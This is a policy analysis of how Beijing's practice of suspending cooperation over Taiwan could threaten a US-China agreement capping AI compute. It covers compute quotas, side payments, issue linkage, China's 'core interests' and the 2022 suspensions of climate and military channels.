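# China's Suspension of Cooperation over Taiwan and the Risk to an AI Compute Agreement

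## Compute caps, unequal quotas and payment through other issues

Compute is the computing capacity, mainly advanced chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A compute cap is an agreed limit on the compute that a state may hold or use for training AI, and a quota is one state's share of the capped compute. No governments have agreed on a cap yet. Researchers who propose one look first to the United States and China, where developers build most of the world's leading AI systems, so disputes between the two over Taiwan could affect an agreement.

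Beijing claims Taiwan, a self-governing island, as its own territory. It often suspends cooperation on unrelated subjects with governments whose actions on Taiwan it considers unacceptable, as it did with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taipei. Beijing could suspend a compute cap in the same way. If China had accepted a smaller quota than the United States in return for benefits in trade or technology, suspending the cap would put those benefits at risk, which might restrain Beijing. But Washington would badly want to keep the cap, which might tempt Beijing to threaten to suspend it.

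### Why limit compute

Developers train a model by running huge quantities of text and other data through thousands of chips, which adjust the model's internal numbers a little at a time. This effort is usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. Training with more FLOP has generally produced more capable models. Better algorithms also improve capability, but they can be sent across a border in an email. Advanced chips are costly physical objects made in a handful of factories, most of them in Taiwan, and a data centre with thousands of them uses a conspicuous amount of electricity. A government that wants to slow AI down, and to check that a rival is slowing down as well, can therefore do more by controlling chips than by controlling algorithms.

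People who want to slow AI development mostly fear that developers will build systems nobody can control. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make this case at length in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. They argue that nobody knows how to make an AI far smarter than people pursue the goals its makers intend. Many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 percent, and Scher and colleagues think a risk of that size justifies a halt of years or decades. They grant that experts disagree about the odds, and that as of mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

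*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the UN Security Council that AI threatens global security. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for small agreements first, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then for ways for governments to verify each other's commitments. These proposals fall well short of a compute cap, but a cap would need the same kind of verification.

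The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would put the United States and China jointly in charge, as the first members of an Executive Council that could admit other states later. Both have to take part because neither can stop the AI race alone. If the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. The coalition would then bring in the rest of the world by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by sanctioning countries that held out.

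The agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times what the draft would allow. To verify compliance, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones as they leave the factory, and forbid anyone to gather more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. The H100 is a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations per second each, 16 chips would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so cheating with a cluster just under the chip limit would be slow.

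Fixed limits like these become less restrictive over time, because the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability have fallen about threefold a year. A 16-chip limit would have to shrink to about five chips after one year and about two after two years to cap capability at the same level. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on algorithms as well, which they concede is controversial.

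China would receive no payment under this plan. The main text sets no national quotas either, so the same ceiling on training runs would bind everyone. China would gain equal standing with the United States on the Executive Council and the right to check American compliance by its own means. It would also gain from the end of the American lead in AI, which Scher and colleagues list among the drawbacks of their plan. Beijing might value these gains highly, but an American president would find it hard to win support for the plan because the United States, as the leader, would give up more.

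### Paying for the smaller share

Capping each country's total compute instead, with a larger quota for the United States, would spare Washington that loss. But China would be agreeing in writing to second place in a field it is competing to lead, and it could refuse and keep building. President Donald Trump made roughly this point to reporters on 20 November 2026, when he said that China makes chips too and will make its own if American companies do not sell to it (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Even a Chinese leadership that shared the fear of uncontrollable AI would have a reason to say no, unless it received something in return for accepting the smaller quota.

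Suppose one neighbour plays the drums and another wants quiet after nine in the evening. The drummer would lose playing time and gain nothing by stopping at nine, so the neighbour offers to mow his lawn every week. The mowing is a side payment, a benefit given to someone so that he accepts terms he would otherwise refuse. Mowing only as long as the drummer stops at nine is issue linkage, which means making conduct on one issue depend on conduct on another. Both neighbours are better off. But if they later quarrel over a fence, the drummer can easily put pressure on his neighbour by threatening to play after nine.

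States also exchange one concession for another. China has tied larger purchases of American farm goods to tariff cuts by both sides, the US broadcaster VOA reported in November 2026. Both parts of that deal concern commerce, where swaps are routine. Accepting a compute cap in exchange for tariff cuts would link security to trade.

In this invented example, which no government or researcher has proposed, the cap allows 100 units of compute, 60 for the United States and 40 for China. In return for accepting the smaller quota, China receives benefits worth $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year, through cuts in American tariffs on Chinese goods, licences to import American chips, and a share of a joint fund.

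If Beijing estimates that the smaller quota costs it $1.5 billion a month, after counting any gains from a slower and safer race, monthly payments of $2 billion would leave it $500 million a month better off than with no agreement. Washington benefits if it values China's restraint and its own larger quota at more than the $2 billion plus whatever the limit of 60 units costs it. If no payment satisfies both governments, there will be no agreement for Beijing to suspend. The $1.5 billion, like the other figures, is invented, and in practice each side would have good reason to hide its true figure.

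The two governments have been negotiating tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If that is a year's trade, a cut of ten percentage points on the Chinese goods would save at most $3 billion a year, or $250 million a month. The example payment is eight times as large, so it would be a big concession by the standards of current US-China trade diplomacy.

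Chip licences are an odder inducement, because they offer China compute in return for limiting its compute, but they can still be worth having. The imported chips would count against China's 40 units, so its cap would not change, but China would reach it sooner and with better hardware. Beijing wants such chips. Roytburg reported that looser American export controls were among President Xi Jinping's top requests when he came to Washington in September 2026.

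### Why Taiwan divides the two governments

Until the end of 1978 the United States recognised the government in Taipei, which had retreated to the island after losing the Chinese civil war in 1949, as the government of all China. On 1 January 1979 it switched recognition to Beijing. It acknowledged, but did not endorse, the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. A few months later Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which maintains unofficial ties with the island and commits the United States to making available the arms Taiwan needs to defend itself, but leaves open whether American forces would fight. Every administration since has sold Taiwan weapons, and Beijing condemns the sales as interference in its internal affairs. Washington's wording on Taiwan has hardly changed in decades. When Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 he repeated, by Beijing's account, that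 Washington does not support Taiwan independence. Beijing has long wanted him to say that Washington opposes it, as Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* explains. Reuters' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026) reports that Xi told him at the same meeting that the United States should do the "right thing" on Taiwan if it wanted to avoid major setbacks in relations. Trump faces opposing pressure at home. The conservative Heritage Foundation (2026) urged him to make clear that arms sales follow Taiwan's security needs and US law and are not bargaining leverage with Beijing. A president who took that advice would keep selling arms whatever else the two governments had signed.

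### Official talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations were mismatched, as Washington sent a team of technical experts and Beijing's team included political and foreign-policy officials. The two sides also seem to have wanted different things. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Washington treated the meeting as a specialised channel for managing the technology's risks, while Beijing saw it more as a way to steady the whole relationship, somewhat like the earlier climate dialogues. If that is right, it is a bad sign for a compute cap, because climate talks were among those Beijing broke off in August 2022.

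In November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the talks planned for September 2026 as the first official ones devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. They would come more than two years after the Geneva talks.

Trump and Xi reopened the subject at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed the agreement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi also warned Trump at the summit that mishandling Taiwan could lead to conflict. The White House fact sheet on the summit did not mention Taiwan, which Commersant.ge's *China to buy $17 bil in US farm products per year* took as a sign of continuing disagreement.

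The job of restarting the AI talks went to the officials who were already negotiating over trade. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, this was practical because, after many rounds of tariff talks, the trade teams met often and had a fairly stable channel. The analysis also predicted that the AI talks would lean towards trade questions such as export controls. Because the same people now handle both subjects, AI and trade are already somewhat linked, even though no one designed a bargain to link them.

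At the Washington summit in late September 2026, the two governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese State Council called it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (both texts are quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). More importantly, neither government had made clear which incidents would call for an alert or how much each would tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

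By mid-November the channel was still not working. Messages about AI went directly between senior officials, according to sources cited by VOA (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders who endorse a dialogue get a channel rather than a process if they lack agencies that can test models, set thresholds and follow up. The first two months of this channel fit that description.

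The Shenzhen summit of 19 November added an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The public learned of it from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described it on television. No written statement from the talks contained it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details.

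No public account of these talks shows a compute cap under negotiation. The known subjects are incident alerts, methods for testing advanced models, misuse, and human control. On the day he met Xi, Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that he opposed any "robust regulation" of AI. Washington already limits China's compute unilaterally. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* describes a US Commerce Department rule issued days before the summit and aimed largely at Chinese companies. The rule requires data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to obtain an American licence before they give foreign customers access to advanced American chips. China did not consent to that limit and receives nothing for it.

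In early December 2026 the United States and China were in frequent contact, but relations were tense. Their military working groups had met in Washington and Shanghai during November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Over the same weeks Washington announced new tariffs and warned American firms about the risks of doing business in China, and Beijing put export controls on some advanced robots, according to KBC's *US issues rare warning over risks of doing business in China*. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. The agenda covers trade, AI regulation and Taiwan, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German investor site's article that relies on the South China Morning Post. The truce that suspends China's rare-earth export controls and part of its tariffs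 on American goods expires on 10 January 2027.

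## What Beijing calls core interests, and its case for tying cooperation to them

When Beijing suspends cooperation over Taiwan, it accuses the other government of violating China's "core interests", its official term for matters on which it says it will not compromise. A dispute over any of these interests could interrupt an agreement with China, so anyone who signs one needs to know what the term covers.

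### How the term arose

The dispute over Taiwan is much older than the term "core interests". In *China's Assertive Behavior*, the American China scholar Michael Swaine traced the term's history up to early 2011 using the foreign ministry's website and the archives of *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. At first, Chinese official media wrote only of other countries' core interests. In January 2003, China's foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, told the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, that Taiwan was one of China's core interests. Swaine found no earlier official use of the term with a foreign government. The number of *People's Daily* articles that mentioned China's core interests in a foreign-policy context rose from one in 2001 to 260 in 2009 and 325 in 2010.

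Swaine thinks worry about Taiwan probably drove the increase. Chen Shui-bian, Taiwan's president at the time, seemed to Beijing to be moving towards formal independence, possibly with American backing. In March 2005 China's legislature passed the Anti-Secession Law, which provides for the use of force if Taiwan secedes. In the same years Chinese diplomats began pressing other governments to respect China's core interests, with Taiwan as their main example. They added Tibet and Xinjiang in 2006. By early 2011 these were the only three places Swaine could find that the government had officially and repeatedly named as core interests.

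Beijing also wanted the phrase in American documents, and in November 2009 Presidents Hu Jintao and Barack Obama issued a joint statement that called respect for each other's core interests extremely important. Chinese officials then cited the statement in demanding that Washington stop selling arms to Taiwan and that American presidents stop meeting the Dalai Lama. The next joint statement, in January 2011, left the phrase out, and Swaine suspects that Washington wanted to avoid another row at home. The drafters of a compute agreement would have to be careful with its preamble for the same reason.

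### What is on the list

Dai Bingguo, then China's senior foreign-policy official, gave the first public definition of China's core interests in July 2009, at the end of two days of talks in Washington. The transcript of Clinton's *Closing Remarks for U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue* (2009) includes his words in the interpreter's English. He reworked the definition the following year in an essay, *Adhere to the Path of Peaceful Development* (Dai, 2010), and called it his personal understanding. A State Council white paper, *China's Peaceful Development* (2011), made the definition government policy and lengthened it to six items, which *What Are China's Core Interests?* (Feng, 2014) sets out. Xi Jinping used different words when he met Biden in Lima in November 2024, naming four "red lines", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President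 Joe Biden in Lima* (2024).

| Who and when | Items, in the order given |
|---|---|
| Dai Bingguo, July 2009 | China's basic systems and national security; sovereignty and territorial integrity; sustained economic and social development |
| Dai, December 2010 | The form of government and political stability, including Communist Party leadership; sovereignty, territorial integrity and national unity; the basic guarantee for sustainable development |
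| China's State Council, September 2011 | State sovereignty; national security; territorial integrity; national reunification; the political system and social stability; basic safeguards for sustainable development |
| Xi Jinping, November 2024 | The Taiwan question; democracy and human rights; China's path and system; China's right to development |

Only Xi's list names Taiwan. The earlier lists cover it under territorial integrity and reunification, and in 2010 Dai put Communist Party rule ahead of both. Taiwan ranks first because of how officials use the term "core interests". Swaine found that even after Dai's definition, they kept stressing sovereignty and territory and seldom described the political system or the economy as core interests. One likely reason is that foreign governments rarely do anything Beijing can point to as an attack on party rule, whereas an arms sale or a visit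 to Taipei is a specific event with an official responsible for it. In his essay, Dai likewise set out three interests but discussed only Taiwan at any length, and he complained about countries that kept selling it weapons.

Development is the vaguest item. Almost any foreign economic measure could threaten the "basic safeguards" for growth if Beijing chose to see it that way. Feng, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, reports that other scholars have pointed out that the items can also conflict. A war for reunification, for example, could badly damage the economy. Chinese experts disagree about the concept, and Zeng, Xiao and Breslin wrote a study to document the range of their views.

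Some of the vagueness is probably intended, as the South China Morning Post's *Decoding the deliberate ambiguity of China's expanding core interests* argues. Swaine's account of the South China Sea shows what Beijing gains by it. In 2010 the New York Times reported that Chinese officials had told two senior Americans at a meeting that the sea was a core interest. Swaine found no Chinese document that called it one, and well-informed American officials told him the Chinese had not used the term at the meeting. Yet Beijing passed up chances to correct the story. Swaine reasons that confirming it would have alarmed China's neighbours, while denying it would have looked to the Chinese public like a retreat.

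The four red lines were not new in Lima either. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says Xi had set them out to Biden in Bali in 2022. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, nevertheless read the Lima statement as Xi's attempt to set terms for Trump's second administration, which was two months away. That is plausible, since Biden was leaving office and had heard the list before. At the same meeting Xi called the one-China principle and the three joint communiqués the "political foundation" of the relationship. The one-China principle is Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China and that the People's Republic is China's only legal government. The communiqués, issued in 1972, 1979 and 1982, are the joint statements on which the two governments built their relations. Xi also recommended cooperation on artificial intelligence, shortly after saying that nobody must challenge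 the red lines.

### Four cases

Arms sales to Taiwan clearly fall under the definition. On 17 July 2024 a foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, blamed them for China's decision to put off a new round of nuclear arms control talks (Liang 2024, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*). Since the previous round, in November 2023, the State Department had approved four arms packages for Taiwan worth about $1 billion in total. But Beijing has not stopped a channel after every sale, so American officials can be sure that a sale will offend Beijing without knowing whether Beijing will suspend a channel in response.

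A Speaker's visit is harder to classify. Nancy Pelosi's trip to Taipei in August 2022 involved no weapons and no announced change in American policy. Beijing objected because a visit by such a senior politician treats the island somewhat like a state. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced eight countermeasures in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures in Response to Nancy Pelosi's Visit to Taiwan* (2022). The ministry complained that she had gone to "China's Taiwan region" despite China's strong opposition, but it described no particular harm. Because the harm was symbolic, only Beijing could judge how serious it was.

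In March 2021 the United States, the European Union, Britain and Canada imposed sanctions on Chinese officials over the mass detention of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, in Xinjiang. None of these governments disputes that Xinjiang belongs to China, so the sanctions did not violate China's "territorial integrity" in the narrow sense, but Beijing reads the term more broadly. In 2006 Hu Jintao spoke of the fight against "East Turkestan" separatists as a core interest, and Swaine found that from 2009 officials listed "Xinjiang" itself. Xi's red line on democracy and human rights confirms the broader reading.

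Tariffs fall outside the definition, or nearly so. Swaine found unofficial commentators who called trade and the value of the currency core interests, but no official source that did. Beijing's behavior also suggests that tariffs fall outside it, since its officials say they will not bargain over core interests but regularly bargain over tariffs, as in the current talks with Washington. It is less clear whether the definition covers measures designed to hold China back. In Lima, Xi objected to a country depriving another of its right to development to keep its own lead, and Beijing can make the same complaint about American limits on chips.

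### An oasis in a desert

Biden took office in January 2021 hoping to work with China on climate change while opposing it on much else. At a briefing on 27 January, his climate envoy, John Kerry, called climate a "critical standalone issue" (White House 2021). He said the two countries had to keep it separate from their other disputes because China produced about 30 percent of the world's emissions and the United States about 15 percent. He also promised that disputes such as those over intellectual property and the South China Sea would "never be traded" for anything on climate. The promise was meant to reassure Americans who feared he would give way on other matters to get a climate deal, but to Beijing it also meant that cooperating on climate would earn China nothing elsewhere.

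Zhao Lijian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, responded the next day. According to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on January 28, 2021* (2021), he said that cooperation in particular fields, unlike greenhouse flowers that can bloom in winter, depended on relations as a whole. Nobody who interfered in China's domestic affairs, he said, should imagine that they could still ask for its support. At the same press conference he denied the charge of genocide in Xinjiang, which the new secretary of state, Antony Blinken, had just repeated. The nationalist state tabloid Global Times was blunter, writing in a headline that the United States could not partner with China and confront it at the same time, as quoted in The China Project's *Beijing rejects idea of climate as 'standalone issue' in U.S.-China relations* (2021).

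The best-known statement of China's view came that September, when Kerry travelled to Tianjin for climate talks and the foreign minister, Wang Yi, spoke to him by video link. Wang said that the Americans wanted climate to be an "oasis" in the relationship, but that an oasis surrounded by deserts would sooner or later turn into desert too. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021), he also told Kerry that the United States should respond to the "two lists" of demands that Beijing had handed to American diplomats in July. The next day Yang Jiechi, who outranked Wang, told Kerry that cooperation had to benefit both sides and that Washington had to respect China's political system, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Yang Jiechi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John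 Kerry* (2021).

Kerry replied that climate was "not a geostrategic weapon" (Stanway, 2021, *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out of global warming*). Stanway also quotes Alex Wang, a climate expert at the University of California, Los Angeles, who argued that since China's leaders had long said they cut emissions because it was good for China, a quarrel with Washington was no reason to slow down. This is right about what China does at home, since it can build solar farms without talks with Washington. It is less convincing about joint work, because Beijing can stop the meetings and lose little.

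Shi argued in *Climate crisis*, a South China Morning Post commentary, that Beijing saw climate as one part of a grand bargain with the United States. Kerry could negotiate only on climate, and Biden refused to trade concessions for progress on it, so Shi thought Kerry's position was almost impossible.

Beijing still raises Taiwan and cooperation together. When Xi warned Trump about Taiwan in Shenzhen in November 2026, he also offered cooperation on narcotics and on taking back illegal immigrants, according to Outlook India's report of Beijing's account. China had suspended cooperation on both in August 2022.

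### Tactical and substantive linkage

Wang's remark about the desert can be read as a threat or as a forecast. *Why Collaborate?*, a 1980 article by the American political scientist Ernst Haas, offers a way to tell such things apart. It distinguishes tactical linkage, in which a government ties together unrelated issues to gain leverage, from substantive linkage, in which governments join issues because they have come to agree, from shared knowledge, that one affects the other. The drummer who responds to a quarrel over a fence by threatening to play after nine is using tactical linkage. If both neighbours could see that the drumming was shaking the fence loose, the link would be substantive.

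Chinese officials say the issues they link are connected in substance, and for climate they have a case. Experts share data more freely with people they trust, and a leader whom a foreign government has just sanctioned will find it awkward to send a friendly delegation there. Human-rights measures can also affect the supply of solar panels. This happened in June 2021, when American customs officers began detaining solar products made with silicon from Hoshine, a company in Xinjiang, over suspected forced labour.

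The Taiwan cases fit this description badly. A Speaker's trip to Taipei does not change how drug traffickers buy chemicals or how a degree of warming affects harvests. In August 2022 China's foreign ministry chose eight items, none of them on trade, and announced them all on one day. Mistrust alone would have weakened cooperation gradually and in most fields.

The 2024 nuclear talks are the best candidate for an exception. Arms for Taiwan and nuclear weapons both bear on how a war over the island might go, so a government could reasonably want to discuss them together. But Lin did not argue this. He said that talks could continue if Washington respected China's core interests and created the "necessary conditions", terms that could apply to talks on any subject. The State Department replied that tying the nuclear talks to arms for Taiwan undermined strategic stability and made an arms race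 more likely. Haas's substantive linkage requires both sides to accept the connection, and Washington did not.

The suspensions look odd as tactics because Beijing often makes no specific demand. Pelosi had already left Taiwan when the ministry announced its measures, and Lin did not say which arms sale Washington should cancel. Beijing most likely wants to discourage the next visit or arms sale. It may also want to show its own public that it has responded.

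So the suspensions over Taiwan are mostly tactical, which matters for any agreement China might sign. No payment could keep a channel open if bad relations made cooperation impossible, but if Beijing chooses which channels to close, it can weigh what it would lose by closing each one. A payment that stopped along with the channel would add to that loss.

### When Washington ties issues together

Chinese officials can reply that Washington does the same when it suits its interests. In 1974 Congress passed the Jackson-Vanik amendment, which denied normal tariff rates to communist countries that restricted emigration. Its sponsors wanted the Soviet Union to let more Jews leave. Tariffs and exit visas are unrelated, so this was tactical linkage, though for a humane purpose. Moscow rejected the terms, cancelled its trade agreement with the United States in January 1975 and let fewer Jews leave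 that year than in 1974.

The amendment also covered China, so from 1980 American presidents had to renew China's normal tariff rates every year. After Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, members of Congress used the renewals to press Beijing on human rights. In 1993 President Bill Clinton made the next renewal depend on progress. Beijing conceded little, but refusing to renew would have hurt American companies as well as Chinese ones, and in 1994 Clinton renewed the rates and dropped the condition.

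Trump's fentanyl tariffs got more out of Beijing. Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that kills tens of thousands of Americans a year, and traffickers make much of it from Chinese chemicals. In February 2025 Trump put an extra 10 percent tariff on all Chinese goods because, he said, Beijing was doing too little to stop the trade, and in March he doubled it. Most of the goods he taxed had nothing to do with drugs. After he met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, he halved the tariff in return for Chinese action against the chemicals.

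Unlike Beijing's suspensions over Taiwan, the fentanyl tariffs came with a demand that China could meet without giving up anything it called a core interest, which probably explains much of their success. But the tariffs also weaken the American complaint about linkage, because Washington used trade pressure to win concessions on narcotics less than three years after Beijing suspended narcotics cooperation to protest over Taiwan.

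The example bargain would go further in the same direction. Its tariff cuts would be tactical linkage by design, because they are otherwise unrelated to compute. The chip licences come closer to substantive linkage, because the cap limits chips. An American president who signed the bargain could still ask Beijing to keep Taiwan out of it, but would find it much harder to argue, as Kerry did about climate, that compute should stand alone.

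## The August 2022 suspensions, channel by channel

Nancy Pelosi landed in Taipei on the evening of 2 August 2022 and left the next day. By the time China's foreign ministry announced eight countermeasures on 5 August, Chinese forces had begun exercises in six zones around Taiwan and fired missiles over it. The ministry cancelled three military meetings: a talk between theatre commanders, the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, and meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It also suspended cooperation in five fields: the return of illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime, counternarcotics and climate change.

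All eight items affected the executive branch, which had not sent Pelosi to Taiwan. She led the House, and President Biden had no authority to stop the trip, as Associated Press' *China halts climate and military dialogue with US over Pelosi's Taiwan visit* (2022) pointed out. Beijing holds the American government as a whole responsible for any part's actions on Taiwan. An American president could therefore comply fully with a compute agreement and still lose it over a legislator's trip to Taiwan.

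In the ministry's Chinese text, reproduced in China Aerospace Studies Institute's *PRC actions in response to Speaker Pelosi's visit to Taiwan* (2022), the three military items begin with the word for "cancel" and the other five with the word for "suspend". When a meeting is cancelled, the arrangement behind it survives, and the two sides can hold the next one without anybody reversing a decision. Suspending cooperation stops work already under way, such as passing on evidence about a smuggler, and somebody has to decide to start again. The military channels mostly recovered last, although the wording suggested they would recover first.

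In the Chinese wording of its announcement, the ministry cancelled the *arranging* of a phone call between theatre commanders, the officers who run each side's forces in a region. The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2023) reports that the Chinese armed forces had already called off a planned call of this kind in July, before Pelosi travelled. At least one of the eight countermeasures therefore cancelled something that was not yet in place.

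### What Beijing left alone

Beijing did not suspend trade, by far the largest part of the two countries' relationship. Their trade in goods reached a record of about $690 billion in 2022. Cutting it would have hurt Chinese exporters when the economy was already weak and Xi was a few months from a party congress that would give him a third term.

On 26 August, three weeks after the announcement, Chinese regulators reached a new agreement with Washington to let the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that inspects auditors, examine accounting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. Beijing had resisted such inspections for more than a decade. It accepted them during the worst quarrel over Taiwan in a generation because a 2020 law would have forced American stock exchanges to expel Chinese companies whose auditors stayed closed to inspectors, costing those companies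 a great deal of money. A compute cap would also depend on inspections, and this precedent is more encouraging than anything on the list of 5 August. But it is only one case, and an auditor's files are much less sensitive than a data centre.

The embassies also kept working. The White House summoned the Chinese ambassador, Qin Gang, on 4 August, and its spokesman John Kirby said senior officials on both sides had been meeting regularly about the dispute. In September the Chinese defence attaché in Washington briefed a Pentagon official on Beijing's new white paper about Taiwan, and the Pentagon briefed the attaché on its own strategy. The Chinese armed forces could make contact when they needed something. When fighting broke out in Sudan in April 2023, they asked the Americans for help getting Chinese diplomats out of Khartoum, and the Pentagon sent them evacuation routes, according to the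 same US Department of Defense report that lists the calls they had refused.

### Climate

Kerry and his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, had got on well since the Paris agreement of 2015. In September 2021 Wang Yi warned Kerry that climate could not remain an oasis in a desert, but at the Glasgow climate conference that November Kerry and Xie agreed to set up a working group on cutting emissions during the 2020s. As recently as March 2022 Beijing had seemed to be considering whether to handle climate separately, according to The Diplomat's *With Kerry in Beijing, China Signals It Will Go Its Own Way* (2023). The working group had produced nothing concrete by August, as Byford Tsang, an analyst at the climate think tank E3G, pointed out in Climate Home News' *Biden and Xi unshackle Cop27 climate teams to formalise talks*. The suspension therefore mainly stopped promised joint work rather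 than work already under way.

DW's *China imposes sanctions on Nancy Pelosi after Taiwan visit* (2022) reported Kirby's complaint that by closing the channel the Chinese were "actually punishing the whole world". The two envoys kept talking informally. At COP27, the UN climate conference that opened in Egypt in November 2022, they met without agendas, notes or decisions, and Kerry said they needed a signal from their presidents before they could do more. That signal came on 14 November, when Biden and Xi met in Bali and, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2022), "agreed to empower key senior officials" to work on climate and other shared problems. Two days later Kerry told CNN (2022) that formal talks had restarted, a little over three months after Beijing had stopped them, though Beijing never announced that the suspension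 was over.

The talks soon stalled again, and Taiwan was only part of the reason. In January 2023 Xie suffered what Kerry called "something of a stroke" and could not work for about six weeks. Then a Chinese balloon, which Washington said was spying, drifted across the United States, and an American fighter shot it down on 4 February. Secretary of State Blinken postponed the visit to Beijing that the presidents had agreed on in Bali. In April Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, met Pelosi's successor as Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, in California. Climate Home News' *Despite Taiwan and spy balloon tensions, China invites US for climate talks* attributes the lost months to all of these events. The events of August 2022 therefore explain only part of the delay. The climate channel depended on two men in their seventies and could fail for reasons unrelated to geopolitics, and this time Washington was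 the side that postponed a visit.

Kerry went to Beijing from 16 to 19 July 2023, after visits by Blinken and the treasury secretary, Janet Yellen. He told reporters that he had come "to unstick what has been stuck since almost last August", according to VOA (2023), which suggests that he thought little of the restart in Egypt. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs again tied climate to the rest of the relationship. Its readout asked Washington to "properly handle the Taiwan question" in the same passage that praised the potential of climate cooperation. During the visit, Xi told a conference in Beijing that China alone would decide how fast it cut emissions. Asia Society's *Decentering the U.S.-China Relationship in the Climate Agenda* pointed out that the two sides issued no joint statement and did not commit to reviving the working group.

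They did so four months later. The envoys met at the Sunnylands estate in California from 4 to 7 November and published the *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (Kerry and Xie, 2023) on 14 November, the day before Biden and Xi met again at Woodside, near San Francisco. In the statement, the two governments put the working group into operation under the envoys, promised immediate technical work on methane, and said that their 2035 climate targets would cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases. China's earlier targets had dealt mainly with carbon dioxide.

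The interruption lasted three months if the talks in Egypt count as a return, or 15 if it ended only with the working group. Washington made no specific concession in exchange. Biden had said in Bali that American policy on Taiwan had not changed, and the Sunnylands statement does not address the island. Beijing got a calmer relationship, with visits from several American cabinet members and then a summit in the United States.

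### Military talks

The three military channels had different purposes. The Defense Policy Coordination Talks are a yearly policy discussion, and a deputy assistant secretary of defense leads the American side. Meetings under the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement bring together naval and air officers to discuss how their ships and aircraft can avoid accidents. A line between theatre commanders would let the admiral in charge of American forces in the Pacific speak directly to the Chinese general responsible for an area such as the South China Sea.

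Of the eight, the maritime talks are the closest to a treaty obligation. The US Department of Defense says that China's cancellation violated the memorandum that set up the talks. Beijing did not renounce the memorandum, and Washington had no penalty to apply. Signing the memorandum did not protect the talks, and a signature would not reliably protect a compute cap either, although a cap could include penalties that the memorandum lacks.

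In August 2022 the Chinese armed forces also turned down calls from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, although such calls were not on the list of suspended channels. Relations thawed briefly after the Bali summit, when Austin met the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, in Cambodia. But Beijing refused Austin's request to speak to Wei on 4 February 2023, just after the Americans had shot down a Chinese balloon, even though the two governments had set up a defence telephone link for such incidents.

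The military channel stayed closed much longer than the formal climate talks, partly because Beijing kept adding to its grievances. A year after the visit, according to the Pentagon, Chinese officials were still citing American policy on Taiwan, but they also objected to American military activity in the western Pacific and to the sanctions on Li Shangfu, who had become defence minister in March 2023. Washington had sanctioned Li in 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons and did not lift the sanctions. That obstacle disappeared when Beijing dismissed him in October 2023.

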